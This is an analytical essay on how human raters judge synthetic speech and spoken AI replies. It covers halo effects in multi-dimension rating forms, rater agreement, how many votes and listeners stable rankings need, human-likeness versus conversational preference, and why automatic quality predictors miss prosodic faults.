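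Each rater heard two anonymous recordings of the same sentence in random order. The researchers paired voices of the same gender, but each vote still compares only two particular voices, and one system may offer dozens. The rater chose one of four answers: A, B, both good or both bad. The last two are useful because a plain pairwise vote doesn't show whether either voice is good. If all seven systems read Odia terribly, one of them will still top the Odia ranking, and only a large share of "both bad" votes will reveal the problem.

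AI4Bharat reports that each rater judged 150 sentences, but its totals of 120,000 comparisons and 1,900 raters work out to about 63 comparisons each. More importantly, if the votes were spread evenly, each pair of recordings would have roughly one rater, because seven systems make 21 pairs, and 21 pairs across 5,357 sentences give about 112,500 possible comparisons. This is sensible for ranking systems, since a new sentence usually adds more information than a second rating of an old one, but it leaves little data on whether two people who hear the same pair agree.

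### Choosing first and explaining afterwards

The rater first submits her overall choice, which the form locks. She then compares the same two recordings on six dimensions, choosing from the same four answers.

| Dimension | What the rater compares |
|---|---|
| Intelligibility | Clear and correct pronunciation, including of English words |
| Expressiveness | How well the intonation and emotion suit the sentence |
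| Voice quality | How natural and human-like the voice is, and whether it has audible artifacts |
| Liveliness | Energy and pacing, as opposed to monotony |
| Hallucinations | Skipped words and sounds that are not in the text |
| Noise | Hiss, clicks and static |

Intelligibility here is an opinion about pronunciation. Nobody typed out what they heard, as listeners do in the Blizzard Challenge.

AI4Bharat chose this order to avoid post-hoc rationalization, in which people construct reasons after the fact. If raters had filled in the six dimensions first, they might have voted for whichever voice won more of them, even if they preferred listening to the other one. Locking the overall vote first prevents this, but the vote can still influence the dimension ratings. If a rater has just voted for A, answering that A was not more expressive would make her vote look odd.

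The researchers then trained a program to predict each overall choice from the six dimension answers, and it was right 86.1% of the time. They used a method called SHAP to measure how much each dimension contributed to the predictions. SHAP calculates how much a prediction changes when one answer, such as the one on liveliness, is added to the program's inputs, and averages this change over every order in which the six answers could be added. By this measure, expressiveness and intelligibility were the most important.

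These results may give developers a reason to fix intonation and pronunciation before hiss, but an accuracy of 86.1% would be possible even if the dimensions had no influence on anyone's choice. If raters picked A or B by tossing a coin and then, to be consistent, called the winner more expressive 86% of the time, a program could predict their choices from expressiveness with 86% accuracy.

A smaller technical problem is that expressiveness and liveliness overlap, since a monotonous voice is likely to lose on both. When two inputs carry much the same information, SHAP has to split the credit between them. That split depends more on how the program works than on what the listeners valued, so liveliness could matter more than its share suggests.

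### The halo effect

The halo effect is the influence of an overall impression on judgments of particular qualities. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) demonstrated it in *The Halo Effect* with a teacher's accent, among other things. They showed 118 students a videotaped interview with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a fairly strong accent. Half saw a version in which he was warm and respectful towards students, while the rest saw one in which he was cold and explained, for instance, that he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading.

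The students first said how much they would like him as a teacher, then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent, the same order as in AI4Bharat's form. About half of those who saw the warm version found his accent appealing, while the overwhelming majority of those who saw the cold version found it irritating. Ratings of his appearance and mannerisms shifted in the same direction.

To check whether he had really smiled more in the warm interview, Nisbett and Wilson showed the tapes without sound to 34 more students, who rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in both versions. Silent tapes can't rule out that he softened his accent when he was being nice, so the evidence is weakest for accent, the quality closest to a synthetic voice.

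The students were unaware of this. Most of those asked said that their liking for the teacher had not affected their other ratings. Those who had seen the cold version said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, when in fact disliking him had made them rate those features lower. Researchers therefore can't establish why raters chose a voice by asking them, even if the answers are sincere.

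Nisbett and Wilson also explain why a correlation alone does not prove a halo. Pleasant people may be better looking on average. In the same way, the voice that raters prefer may in fact be the more expressive one, and 86.1% may be a fair measure of how much expressiveness matters to them. The Indian data are consistent with both a halo and a real difference in expressiveness.

A halo effect can influence ratings most when a quality is hard to define, as expressiveness is. *Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues, 2026) broke naturalness down into ten dimensions and used clips with one deliberate fault each, such as stress on the wrong syllable. Three professional linguists judged every clip on all the dimensions that applied, including those the researchers had not altered, so the results can show whether one fault lowers ratings on other dimensions. Their agreement (Krippendorff's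 alpha) was 0.82 for syllable stress but only 0.46 for expressiveness and 0.47 for intonation, even though they were answering yes or no about deliberate faults. An AI4Bharat rater comparing the expressiveness of two decent voices has a harder job, and if she is unsure, she can easily fall back on the vote she has just cast.

One remedy is to ask the questions in separate tasks. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) tried this in *RankME* with 300 computer-written texts, each rated by three online workers. When the workers rated everything in one task on a six-point scale, the correlation between naturalness and overall quality was 0.54. In separate tasks, it was −0.01.

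This looks like a halo disappearing, but workers in the separate naturalness task also no longer saw the facts that the text was supposed to convey. Unreliable ratings are probably not the main explanation. Agreement on naturalness was very poor on the six-point scale (ICC 0.12), which could have hidden a real link, but the correlation stayed near zero with a better rating method that raised the ICC to 0.42. Unexpectedly, the correlation between quality and informativeness (whether the text included the right facts) rose from 0.00 to 0.54 when the tasks were separate. Splitting up the questions seems to change what people pay attention to in ways that go beyond removing a halo. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, points out that it also costs more, because several tasks have to be run instead of one.

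A better test for the Indian voices would use one rater's dimension answers to predict the overall choice of another rater who heard the same two recordings, since the second rater's choice can't have influenced the first rater's answers. Accuracy would fall anyway because people differ, so the fair baseline is how well one rater's overall choice predicts another's. If the dimension answers predicted about as well, they would be capturing something that listeners share. AI4Bharat's data has about one rater per pair, so it can hardly support this test.

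### VOICE-H puts the dimensions first

*VOICE-H*, a ranking of TTS systems by the user-research company Askable Labs, uses the opposite order. Raters first score both samples for naturalness, accuracy, and emotion and tone, then state an overall preference on a five-step scale from "Strongly Prefer A" to "Strongly Prefer B" and explain it in writing. The texts are emotional passages from real interviews, ten seconds to three minutes long, and the comparisons include the original speaker's recording as well as the synthetic versions.

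In its October results for English, Askable Labs (2026) used 15,217 comparisons by 725 people to rank 17 TTS models and a set of human recordings. The human recordings came ninth. This doesn't show that eight models speak better than people, because the recordings came from online interviews, some with traffic or crying babies in the background. Human clips lost 138 of the 180 comparisons in which raters complained about their sound quality. Askable Labs also notes that people in interviews often describe emotional events in a flat voice. A studio recording of an actor might well have ranked higher.

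The human recordings came third from last on accuracy, meaning how accurately raters thought each voice pronounced the text. Misreading is very unlikely to explain this, because the text for each human clip was a transcript of that recording, which staff had checked by hand. Raters may have taken "accuracy" to cover muffled words, hesitations or unfamiliar accents. Askable Labs concludes that weak accuracy lowered the overall preference for the human clips, but raters could equally have marked down the accuracy of clips they disliked for other reasons.

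Putting the dimensions first does not remove the halo effect, because a rater has heard both samples and formed an overall impression before she answers anything. This order also adds the risk that AI4Bharat wanted to avoid, that raters will reach a verdict by adding up their own scores. Researchers could measure the effect of order by giving each version of the form to half the raters, but neither study did.

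Both studies found that expression matters a great deal. Askable Labs estimated how well each dimension predicts overall preference and gave emotion and tone a weight of 46%, naturalness 35% and accuracy 19%. Expression scores highly whichever question comes first, which is mildly reassuring. But VOICE-H uses passages chosen for their emotion, which makes emotion more likely to decide a vote, and a halo effect could influence both studies.

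Pronunciation was one of the two most important dimensions in the Indian study and the least important in VOICE-H. Both results could be correct, because a dimension's weight depends on how much the systems differ on it as well as how much listeners care about it. For example, if a voice always loses the vote when it misreads a word, but only one pair in fifty contains a misread word, pronunciation decides 2% of the votes and gets a tiny weight, even though listeners care about it a lot. If every system read every word correctly, pronunciation would have zero weight.

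The weights in VOICE-H shifted in this way. When a comparison included a human recording, raters saw larger differences in accuracy, and the weight of accuracy rose from 19% to 27% while that of naturalness fell from 35% to 28%. Raters' comments are consistent with this. They excused mispronunciations in 274 of 609 mentions, but counted wrong or missing words against the voice in 255 of 326. Overall, raters rarely chose a voice because it was accurate, though they often rejected one that made serious mistakes.

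The Indian sentences were full of formulas, abbreviations and English words, which gave the systems many more chances to differ in pronunciation. I would expect pronunciation to carry less weight if the same raters compared the same systems on plain sentences. The lower weights for noise and hallucinations likewise don't show that listeners tolerate skipped words. An agent that drops "not" from a dosage instruction has a serious fault, even if it does so too rarely to affect a ranking.

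### SpeechJudge and how often two raters agree

In *SpeechJudge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 69 paid raters compared 99,000 pairs of clips in Chinese, English and a mixture of the two, made by six TTS models that imitate a voice from a short sample. They judged intelligibility separately for each clip, checking the audio against the text and marking whether the voice had added, dropped or misread any words. They then compared the two clips for naturalness on a five-point scale from "A much more natural" to "B much more natural", with a tie in the middle.

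The intelligibility check has a right answer, so it is less prone to a halo effect than asking which voice was clearer. Unlike a comparison, it also distinguishes two perfect clips from two clips that both contain mistakes. However, it is fairly crude, because one slip in a long sentence fails a clip just as a garbled paragraph does.

Even so, intelligibility affected the naturalness votes. The guidelines told raters to ignore minor errors in individual words but let them count a large number of errors against naturalness. Zhang and colleagues found that raters tended to prefer a clip that was much easier to understand, which hid subtler differences in naturalness. To isolate naturalness, they kept only pairs of clips whose word error rates, measured by speech recognition software, were less than 12 percentage points apart. This cut the set of clear preferences from 79,000 pairs to 44,000.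 The same filter would be wrong for a test of which voice to use on a telephone line, since callers need to understand the words.

SpeechJudge's advantage over the other two designs is that at least two people judged every pair, with a third brought in if they disagreed. VOICE-H collected only about one vote for each pair of systems on each passage. Counting answers as A, B or tie, two randomly chosen SpeechJudge raters agreed 50.7% of the time. After the researchers removed ties, agreement rose to 69.0%, compared with the 50% expected if raters chose between A and B at random. In about 12% of all pairs, three raters gave three different answers.

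Raters agreed more about Chinese than about English (74.4% against 61.7% on ordinary speech with ties removed). Most raters were native Mandarin speakers who had learned English as a second language, and Zhang and colleagues think this explains the gap. They also suggest that the models may speak English better than Chinese, which would leave smaller differences to hear in English. The study can't separate the two explanations, but the first supports AI4Bharat's decision to recruit native speakers of each language.

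The 69% figure also helps in judging the 86.1% from India. If two raters agree on 69% of pairs, always choosing the more popular answer would match an individual rater's choice at most 81% of the time. If Indian raters differ from each other about as much, a program that reaches 86.1% must also be using something specific to the rater. Her dimension answers could supply that in two ways. She may hear A as more expressive when most people don't, or she may have ticked "A" for expressiveness because she had just voted for A. The comparison is rough, since the studies used different languages, systems and questions, and raters may agree more when the systems are further apart in quality. But it suggests that developers could predict less than 86.1% of listeners' preferences from the audio alone.

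Automatic judges do much worse. Zhang and colleagues tested them on 1,000 pairs about which the human raters were unanimous. UTMOS, the automatic naturalness predictor, picked the same clip as the humans 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. The figure was 69.1% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 77.2% for a model the researchers trained on their own data.

### How many raters a stable order needs

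In the Indian study, the ranking of the systems became stable with 100 to 200 raters and about 1,000 sentences, but the scores took longer to settle. This is expected with Elo scores, because the ranking depends only on which of two systems is ahead, while the scores also depend on the size of the lead.

Suppose A's true lead over B is 100 Elo points. A hundred independent votes are practically enough to establish the order, since the chance that they put B ahead is well below 1%, but they leave the size of the lead very uncertain. Estimating it to within 10 points either way would take about 5,000 votes.

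Seven systems make 21 pairs. If the systems differ widely in quality, it is easy to tell which is ahead in most pairs, but the remaining few can be very hard. At the top of the English VOICE-H ranking, for example, Eleven v4 has 1,109.1 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS has 1,107.1. If the true gap is 2 points, it would take around 116,000 votes between those two models alone before a 95% interval excluded a tie, nearly as many votes as AI4Bharat collected for all its systems and languages together. A gap that small hardly matters to a buyer, so it makes more sense to call the models level, as Askable Labs does with its top four.

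These sums treat every vote as independent, but votes from the same rater are related, and so are votes on a passage that a system reads badly. Askable Labs accounts for this by resampling whole raters, and separately whole passages, instead of single votes when it computes its intervals. Eleven v4's 2-point lead then has an interval from −24 to 32 points when raters are resampled and from −34 to 36 when passages are. Its 97-point lead over Eleven v3 in French is much more secure, with an interval from 63 to 136 points when raters are resampled.

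The Indian study needs a figure for the number of sentences as well as the number of raters, because ten thousand people listening to the same twenty sentences would establish very precisely which system reads those twenty best, but not which would read other sentences best. The number of raters each recording needs depends on whether the tester wants to rank systems or judge that recording.

The figures of 100 to 200 raters and 1,000 sentences apply to these seven systems, and comparing systems with closer ratings would require more of both. The study averaged about 190 raters and 536 sentences per language, so the ranking for Tamil or Odia alone may be less reliable than the combined ranking for all ten languages. The combined ranking can also hide differences between languages. In VOICE-H, Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.1 Flash comes fifth among the TTS models in English, seventh in Spanish and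 twelfth in French, where listeners complained far more about its pronunciation. For a company choosing a voice for callers in Chennai, the votes of Tamil speakers are more relevant than the combined ranking, even though there are fewer of them.

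## Sounding human versus being the agent people want to talk to

AI4Bharat's raters chose which of two voices they preferred overall and then judged how human-like the two were, so the first answer could affect the second. Girard and colleagues avoided this in their November 2026 study by asking one group of listeners which agent sounded more like a real person and another group which agent they would rather talk to. If a system does well with one group and badly with the other, the most likely reason is that the groups were asked different questions.

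### A caller, a reply and two agents

The replies came from actors who improvised as customer-service representatives. The researchers used 120 of their turns, where a turn is what one person says before the other speaks. Six commercial TTS systems spoke the same words in eight voices each, for a total of 48 voices, or 5,760 recordings if every voice spoke every turn.

On each trial, a listener heard the caller's turn and then two agents giving the same reply in identical words, so nobody could prefer an agent for its better answer. Listeners needed to hear the caller's turn to judge the delivery, because the same delivery can be right for one caller and wrong for another. A bright "That's all sorted for you!" suits someone who has just changed her address, but it may annoy someone who has spent forty minutes on hold.

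The researchers also filtered the audio to sound like a telephone call. A traditional phone line carries only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, which removes much of the hiss in an "s" and some of the depth in a low voice. Callers lose these details too, so the filter makes the test more realistic, but it may hide flaws that people would hear from the same agent in an app with better sound.

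Each pair played in both orders, and the study included attention checks to catch people who clicked without listening.

An agent may win a trial because its system is better, its voice is especially likeable, that particular recording came out well, or the listener has unusual taste. Girard and colleagues separated these explanations with a mixed Bradley–Terry model. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives each agent a single strength. The mixed version builds that strength from the system's average, how much better or worse the voice is than that average, and how much better or worse the clip is than the voice usually is. It also allows for differences between listeners.

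Models of this kind can separate the parts because the parts recur in different combinations. If one voice loses on nearly every turn while the system's other seven voices win, the problem is probably the voice. If a usually successful voice loses only when it reads one particular refund policy, the problem is probably that clip. These models also pull estimates based on few votes towards the average, as TTS Arena's ranking does.

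### The ranking changes with the question

Listeners chose Rime's voices 68% of the time on human-likeness but only 49% of the time on conversational preference. For Google's voices, the shares were 33% and 49%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the human-likeness shares imply that listeners would pick Rime over Google as the more human of the two roughly three times in four. A developer who had asked only about human-likeness would have thought Rime far ahead of Google.

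Some of this may be because people agree less about whom they want to talk to than about who sounds human, and disagreement pulls every share towards 50%. In the second part of the study, the share of trials in which listeners chose the systems over human actors also moved towards 50%, from 19% on human-likeness to 36% on preference. In Bradley–Terry terms, the actors' lead on preference was about 40% of their lead on human-likeness. If Rime's advantage and Google's disadvantage had shrunk by the same proportion, Rime would have got about 57% on preference and Google about 43%. Instead, Rime lost its whole advantage and Google caught up. Disagreement alone would also have kept the systems in the same order, but Girard and colleagues found that some ranked higher on human-likeness and others on preference.

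*Natural ≠ Preferred*, a test by Podonos, which sells voice evaluations, also found different winners for the two questions, but in this test Rime's Arcana v3 came first on preference and Deepgram's Aura 2 sounded most human. It therefore seems unwise to conclude that Rime makes human-sounding voices that people don't want to talk to. The two tests used different material, and Podonos asked which audio people preferred "in general", not which agent they would rather talk to.

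The two judgments understandably differ. A bored man at the end of a long shift sounds entirely human, but few callers would choose to talk to him. In Pandey and colleagues' terms, his voice is human-like but not appropriate. A listener who imagines talking to an agent is probably judging both qualities to some degree.

A voice can also be pleasant without sounding very human. In *Is there an uncanny valley for speech?*, a 2024 study of reactions to realistic synthetic voices, listeners rated voices with reduced pitch variation about twice as high for being "pleasant" and "friendly" as for being "like a human". But none of the TTS voices in that study reached an average of 50% for human-likeness, so it mostly shows that people can like an obviously artificial voice. Girard and colleagues found the gap among much more convincing voices.

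Very expressive voices have the opposite problem. Askable Labs collected 179 comparisons in which raters used words such as "breathy", "sexy" or "sultry", and 80 of them involved one model, Cartesia's Sonic 3.5. Some of those raters enjoyed the delivery and others found it inappropriate, as a dental clinic's patients might.

### Actors as a human baseline

In the second study, one of the two agents was always the actor's original recording. The systems' share was 19% on human-likeness, equivalent to a lead of about 250 Elo points for the actors, and 36% on preference, equivalent to a lead of about 100 points. Cartesia, the most preferred system, reached 49% on preference, almost level with the actors.

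Systems won 17 percentage points more trials on preference than on human-likeness. If both groups of listeners had similar tastes, then in at least 17% of trials a listener asked both questions would have picked the actor as the more human agent and the system as the one to talk to. The true share could be higher, because some listeners may have made the opposite choices, which would have reduced the difference.

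Actors are a demanding baseline because they speak for a living. They were also improvising their lines, so they had a good idea of how each sentence should sound, whereas a TTS system has to work that out from the text. Ordinary people scored much lower in VOICE-H, partly because their recordings were noisy. Busy customer-service staff would probably score somewhere between the two. Saying that a system is "as good as a human" therefore means little unless the tester specifies which people it was compared with and how they were recorded.

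Bailly and colleagues' objection that a recording can't adapt to its listener applies here too. Girard's actors were playing parts in a conversation rather than reading isolated sentences, but the listener took no part in that conversation. The 49% shows that Cartesia's voices can match a recorded actor for one turn, but not that callers would like the agent as much as a person over a whole call.

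Listeners preferred human voices more clearly in an earlier experiment. In *Attractive synthetic voices*, Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri (2025) asked 75 Americans to rate four human and four TTS voices. On the question "How much would you like to interact with this person?", the human voices averaged 4.10 out of 7 and the synthetic ones 3.49. Listeners later mistook the synthetic voices for human 45% of the time, so sounding like a machine can't be the whole reason for the lower scores.

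The experiment differs from Girard's in two important ways. The researchers generated their TTS clips in December 2022, so the voices are very old for this field. Every voice also said the same sentence, "Kids are talking by the door", in several emotional tones and with no conversation around it. Across clips, willingness to interact with a voice had a correlation of 0.96 with its attractiveness. With so little to go on, people seem to have decided whether they wanted to interact with a voice by whether they liked it. A caller's turn gives listeners a situation to imagine, but some of what Girard and colleagues call conversational preference may still be a liking for attractive voices.

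### One voice can misrepresent a system

A company usually sells many voices under one system's name, but many comparisons test only one of them. Girard and colleagues tested eight, and on both judgments the variation among a system's voices was about three-quarters of the variation between systems. Changing the voice can therefore matter nearly as much as changing the supplier.

Take two invented systems with three voices each. The numbers are Bradley–Terry strengths.

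| | Voice 1 | Voice 2 | Voice 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| System B | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 0.0 |

System A is better on average and would win about 59% of votes if raters compared all nine pairs of voices equally often, but B leads in three of those pairs. If a tester picks A's voice 3 and B's voice 1, for example, B leads by 0.8 and listeners choose it 69% of the time. Collecting more votes on that pair would only confirm B's lead.

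The study's figure of three-quarters gives a rough estimate of how often this would happen if systems' averages and the voices within each system both follow a bell curve, and the tester has unlimited votes. If she picks one voice at random from each of two systems, she will put the worse system ahead about one time in five. With eight voices per system, the risk falls below one in ten. Matching the two voices by gender, as the arena Voice Showdown does, removes only the variation that comes from gender.

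*EmergentTTS-Eval* (2025), a test that uses an AI model as the judge, also found that win rates varied between voices of the same system. The variation was greatest for emotional sentences and paralinguistics (sounds and tones that carry feeling without words) and smallest for pronunciation. This is probably because all of a system's voices are likely to stumble over the same difficult name, but some will sound much more sorry than others when they apologise. Testing one voice may therefore be enough to check how a system reads out order numbers, but not how it handles complaints.

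In Girard's study each voice belongs to one system, so a voice's poor ratings could be due to the speaker it imitates or to the way the system reproduces that speaker. An older dataset can separate the two, because its 13 speech-generating systems all imitated the same speakers. Williams, Rownicka and colleagues (2020) used it to study how to predict listeners' ratings of synthetic voices automatically. The listeners had imagined working in a call centre and rated, from 1 to 10, whether each caller was a machine or a human. Some speakers were rated well and others badly, whichever system imitated them, so part of a system's apparent quality may come from a good choice of voice actor.

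A dental clinic will use only one voice, so it would do better to compare the individual voices it is considering than to pick the system with the best average and accept its default voice. In the invented example, B's voice 1 is stronger than two of A's three voices.

### Automatic scores that point the wrong way

Girard and colleagues also tried three automatic naturalness predictors on the voices: UTMOS, its successor UTMOSv2, and NISQA. Voices that scored higher on two of these predictors tended to be less human-like. None of the three predicted conversational preference.

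An experiment with Japanese speech helps to explain this. Takagi, Kawamura and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations*, damaged speech in controlled ways and compared the predictors' scores with those of 15 native listeners. When the damage was noise, clipping or heavy compression, UTMOS, UTMOSv2 and NISQA ranked the conditions in nearly the same order as the listeners did. The researchers then left the sound clean and swapped high and low pitch accents, which in Japanese can change what a word means. The listeners' average score fell from 4.00 with no swaps to 3.19 with a few and 2.16 with many, while no predictor's score moved by more than 0.1.

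The predictors weren't trained on Japanese speech, which may explain some of that. But Bamgbose and colleagues found similar gaps in English. Glitches in the sound changed UTMOSv2 and NISQA scores, but wrong sounds within words, stress on the wrong syllable and pauses in the wrong place had no significant effect, though a linguist can hear all three easily. Predictors can also penalise things that aren't faults. Onda and colleagues ran UTMOS on recordings of real Japanese people speaking English and found that less proficient speakers tended to get lower scores. Cleaning up the recordings raised the correlation between proficiency and score from 0.42 to 0.55, so background noise wasn't the cause.

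Takagi and colleagues found that all three of these predictors gave higher scores to people with lower-pitched voices, with correlations between pitch and score ranging from −0.53 to −0.72. For human listeners, the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). A developer who uses these tools to compare voices could be measuring how deep the voices are.

The predictors still have some use. Williams and colleagues trained one whose scores correlated highly with people's, but the systems in their data ranged from poor to good. A program that detects buzzing will rank voices fairly well when some buzz and others don't. Current commercial voices rarely buzz and differ mostly in delivery, which the predictors handle badly. That doesn't quite explain why, for two of the predictors in Girard's study, higher scores went with lower human ratings. Perhaps the cleanest, smoothest voices get the best scores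 but sound the least like a person making up a reply on the spot, though nobody has tested this.

### What went with being chosen

Measurements of delivery were more informative. On both questions, listeners tended to choose agents that spoke faster and paused less between clauses. When choosing which agent they wanted to talk to, they also tended to prefer more pitch variation.

In VOICE-H, raters also mentioned the pauses and hesitations of one model, Lightning V3.1, unfavourably 82 times and favourably twice. One French rater complained that Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS paused too long at commas. A voice that halts at every comma sounds as if it is reading, because people who know what they are going to say run their clauses together.

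Still, these are correlations. A system that speaks quickly may also have better intonation, and listeners may have chosen it for that. Isolating the effect of speed requires changing a voice's speed and nothing else, which Takagi and colleagues did with four Japanese speakers, at speeds from half to double the original. Naturalness ratings peaked in the middle of the range. Girard's result therefore doesn't show that developers should keep speeding up their agents. A caller writing down a booking reference needs the pauses, and neither of Girard's questions tests whether she got the number right.

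The listeners were in the United States, and people elsewhere may want something different from a customer-service voice. In the accent study by Onda and colleagues, for example, Japanese listeners rated the naturalness of Japanese speakers' English at 3.33, while native English listeners rated it at 2.75.

The agents' words also came from people. On a real call, a language model writes the agent's words, which may be longer and stiffer than anything an actor would improvise. A voice that works well for a short, chatty reply could be tiresome over three sentences of policy. The study didn't include speech-to-speech models, which can respond to the caller's tone as well as her words. Because the listeners heard recordings of single turns, no agent could interrupt them, mishear them or keep them waiting.

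## How many raters a spoken preference needs

Girard and colleagues gave both agents the same words, so listeners could only prefer one for its delivery. Real agents also choose what to say, and a rater who hears two different answers judges the content and the voice together. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) measured how much people agree on such answers, and whether they prefer the same answers when listening as when reading. Their figures also give a rough idea of how many ratings a developer has to pay for.

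### The same replies, read or heard

The answers came from PRISM, a public collection of 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 people typed messages to 21 chatbots and scored the replies. Broukhim and colleagues picked 100 pairs of competing replies, including 25 pairs that differed in length by at least 449 characters. The TTS system Kokoro read all 200 replies aloud in one clear, neutral voice, and the researchers replaced clips with audible faults.

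The researchers recruited 106 people in the United States and assigned half to read the replies and half to listen, so nobody judged a spoken reply after reading it. Both groups read the earlier part of the conversation, then got the two replies one after the other. The researchers counterbalanced the order, so each reply came first for some raters and second for others. Listeners had to play each clip to the end before they could replay it or skip around.

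Raters scored each reply in a pair on a slider from 1 ("Terrible") to 100 ("Perfect"), with the number hidden so that they wouldn't fix on a particular figure. They then chose the reply they preferred or a tie. Each person judged 20 pairs, after an attention check that paired a sensible reply with nonsense. The researchers excluded the seven listeners and five readers who preferred the nonsense. That left 46 listeners and 48 readers, or about nine scores per reply in each group.

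Listeners took 47 minutes on average and readers took 27, though both groups found the task equally difficult. If raters are paid by the hour, a spoken rating therefore costs about 1.7 times as much as a written one.

### From one rater to nine

The ICC for a single rater was 0.312 for audio and 0.241 for text. The difference was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that listeners agree more than readers. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how people rate meanings, explains that a single-rater ICC is the correlation to expect between two raters' scores, and the ICC for an average is the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate panels. Broukhim and colleagues report ICCs of 0.806 for audio and 0.738 for text for the averages of about nine raters.

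The table applies the Spearman–Brown formula, k·r / (1 + (k−1)·r), to r = 0.312 to show how reliability grows between those two points. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) is the source of the labels. It calls values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and higher values excellent.

| Listeners per reply | Calculation | Reliability | Label |
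|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.312 / 1 | 0.31 | poor |
| 3 | 0.936 / 1.624 | 0.58 | moderate |
| 4 | 1.248 / 1.936 | 0.64 | moderate |
| 9 | 2.808 / 3.496 | 0.80 | good |

Broukhim and colleagues break down the sources of variation in scores for 30 of the pairs. Their breakdown implies that one listener's score for a reply typically differs from the average of a very large panel by about 23 points out of 100 on the slider. The difference falls to about 13 points for the average of three listeners, about 11 for four and about 8 for nine.

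A single listener's score is therefore weak evidence about any particular reply, though scores averaged over many replies can rank systems, as in AI4Bharat's study. Three or four listeners can separate clearly bad replies from good ones, which may be enough for filtering training data. Nine can support a comparison of individual replies if the scores are far apart, but a five-point lead would still mean very little.

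*PainterBench* (2026), a test of AI drawing, rearranges the formula to find the smallest panel that reaches 0.75, which is 3(1 − r)/r, rounded up. This gives seven listeners or ten readers, so nine listeners is not a threshold. The estimate of 0.312 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.229 to 0.378, so reaching 0.75 could take from 5 to 11 listeners. Koo and Li advise judging reliability by the interval rather than the single figure. The interval for the nine-listener average is 0.732 to 0.848, so "moderate to good" is a fairer label than "good".

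The number of raters needed also depends on what they are asked to judge. In tests of Persian synthetic speech, *ParsVoice* (2025) reports the reliability of averages over seven listeners as 0.819 for naturalness, 0.808 for intelligibility and 0.591 for similarity to the original speaker. Working backwards through the formula gives single-rater reliabilities of about 0.39, 0.38 and 0.17. To reach a reliability of 0.75, naturalness would need five listeners and similarity would need 15. In *AegisVox* (2026), a test of a privacy system for medical recordings, five reviewers rated the output on many qualities. Their single-rater ICC was 0.68 for intelligibility and below zero for whether events were still in the right order. These values are imprecise because each part of the test had only 25 items, but it would clearly be unwise to assume that agreement on one question holds for another.

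### Reliable scores and doubtful winners

A reliability of 0.8 may not be high enough to settle which of two replies people prefer. In an appendix to their study, Broukhim and colleagues split each panel at random into two halves, checked whether both halves gave the higher average to the same reply, and repeated this 400 times. On a subset of 30 pairs, the two halves agreed only 56% of the time for the listening panel and 54% for the reading panel, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

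Part of the reason is that the ICC compares all the replies, including answers to different questions. Raters may agree that a clear account of quantum mechanics deserves a higher score than a garbled film recommendation, but disagree about which of two decent film recommendations is better. The halves also had only four or five raters each, and agreement on these 30 pairs was lower than on the full hundred. A full panel would do better than its halves, but a tester who wants to know which reply is better should measure how often raters agree on that, rather than rely on an ICC for scores.

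In the study, a single listener drawn from the panel also picked the same winner as the whole panel 60% of the time. The listener's own scores count toward the panel's average, so even if nine people's preferences were pure noise, each would match the average about 61% of the time. The comparison is rough because a rater who scores both replies equally can't match either winner, but there is little sign that listeners agree on a typical pair.

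Some pairs were much clearer. Broukhim and colleagues had an AI model score the same replies, and in the 20% of pairs where its scores differed most, one listener matched the panel 76% of the time. They suggest using two raters for these pairs and three for the rest, which cuts the cost of the clear pairs by a third. This is a sensible saving, but three raters are far too few to establish a winner in the close pairs.

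The same problem affects the study's most striking result, that listeners and readers gave the higher average to the same reply in only 53 of the 100 pairs. Broukhim and colleagues take this as evidence that people prefer different answers when they hear them, but it is weak evidence on its own because two halves of the reading panel disagreed with each other almost as often.

A statistical model of the score gaps that accounts for rater noise provides better evidence. In that model, the gap between two replies depended on whether people read or heard them. A typical shift was about 13 points, but the shifts went in different directions for different prompts and cancelled out on average. Listening seems to change preferences for some questions, but how many winners it truly reverses is unknown.

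### What people liked when they listened

The biggest reversal came from a request for an interesting fact about fish. One reply gave three facts and the other gave one. Readers preferred the three facts, 82 to 48, and one complained that the other reply gave only one. Listeners preferred the single fact, 91 to 58, and one objected that the longer reply went off course. In another pair, one reply recommended a film and then invented more of the dialogue. Readers barely minded, since they could skip the extra text, but listeners gave that reply 34 and the other 75. These are the most extreme cases out of a hundred, so luck probably exaggerated the differences, but the raters' reasons make sense.

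Readers and listeners both gave longer replies higher scores, and the effect was about 40% larger for readers. That difference is only just statistically significant. It is plausible, because a reader can see at a glance that an answer is long and take this for thoroughness, while a listener has to hear all of it. When explaining their choices, listeners more often used the words "user" and "help", and readers more often used "detail". A developer who picks an agent's language model from written comparisons may therefore choose one whose replies are too long for telephone calls.

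When listeners chose a winner, their scores for the two replies were also closer together, 28 points apart on average compared with 42 for readers. A program that converts scores into votes and counts every gap below 30 points as a tie would discard many real preferences among listeners.

Listeners and readers both scored the second reply slightly higher, by about 2.6 points, so the likely cause is getting the replies one at a time rather than hearing them. In Voice Showdown, votes lean slightly towards the first reply. Broukhim and colleagues recommend scores over simple votes, partly because they say a vote can't be corrected for order afterwards. A single vote can't be, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to many votes can include a term for playing order if the tester recorded it.

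Listeners also rated sound quality on a separate slider, and those who thought a clip sounded better tended to give its content a higher score, even though the same voice read every clip. This may be another halo effect, in which opinions of the sound influenced opinions of the content, or the reverse. Adjusting for the sound-quality ratings did not remove the effects of order and length.

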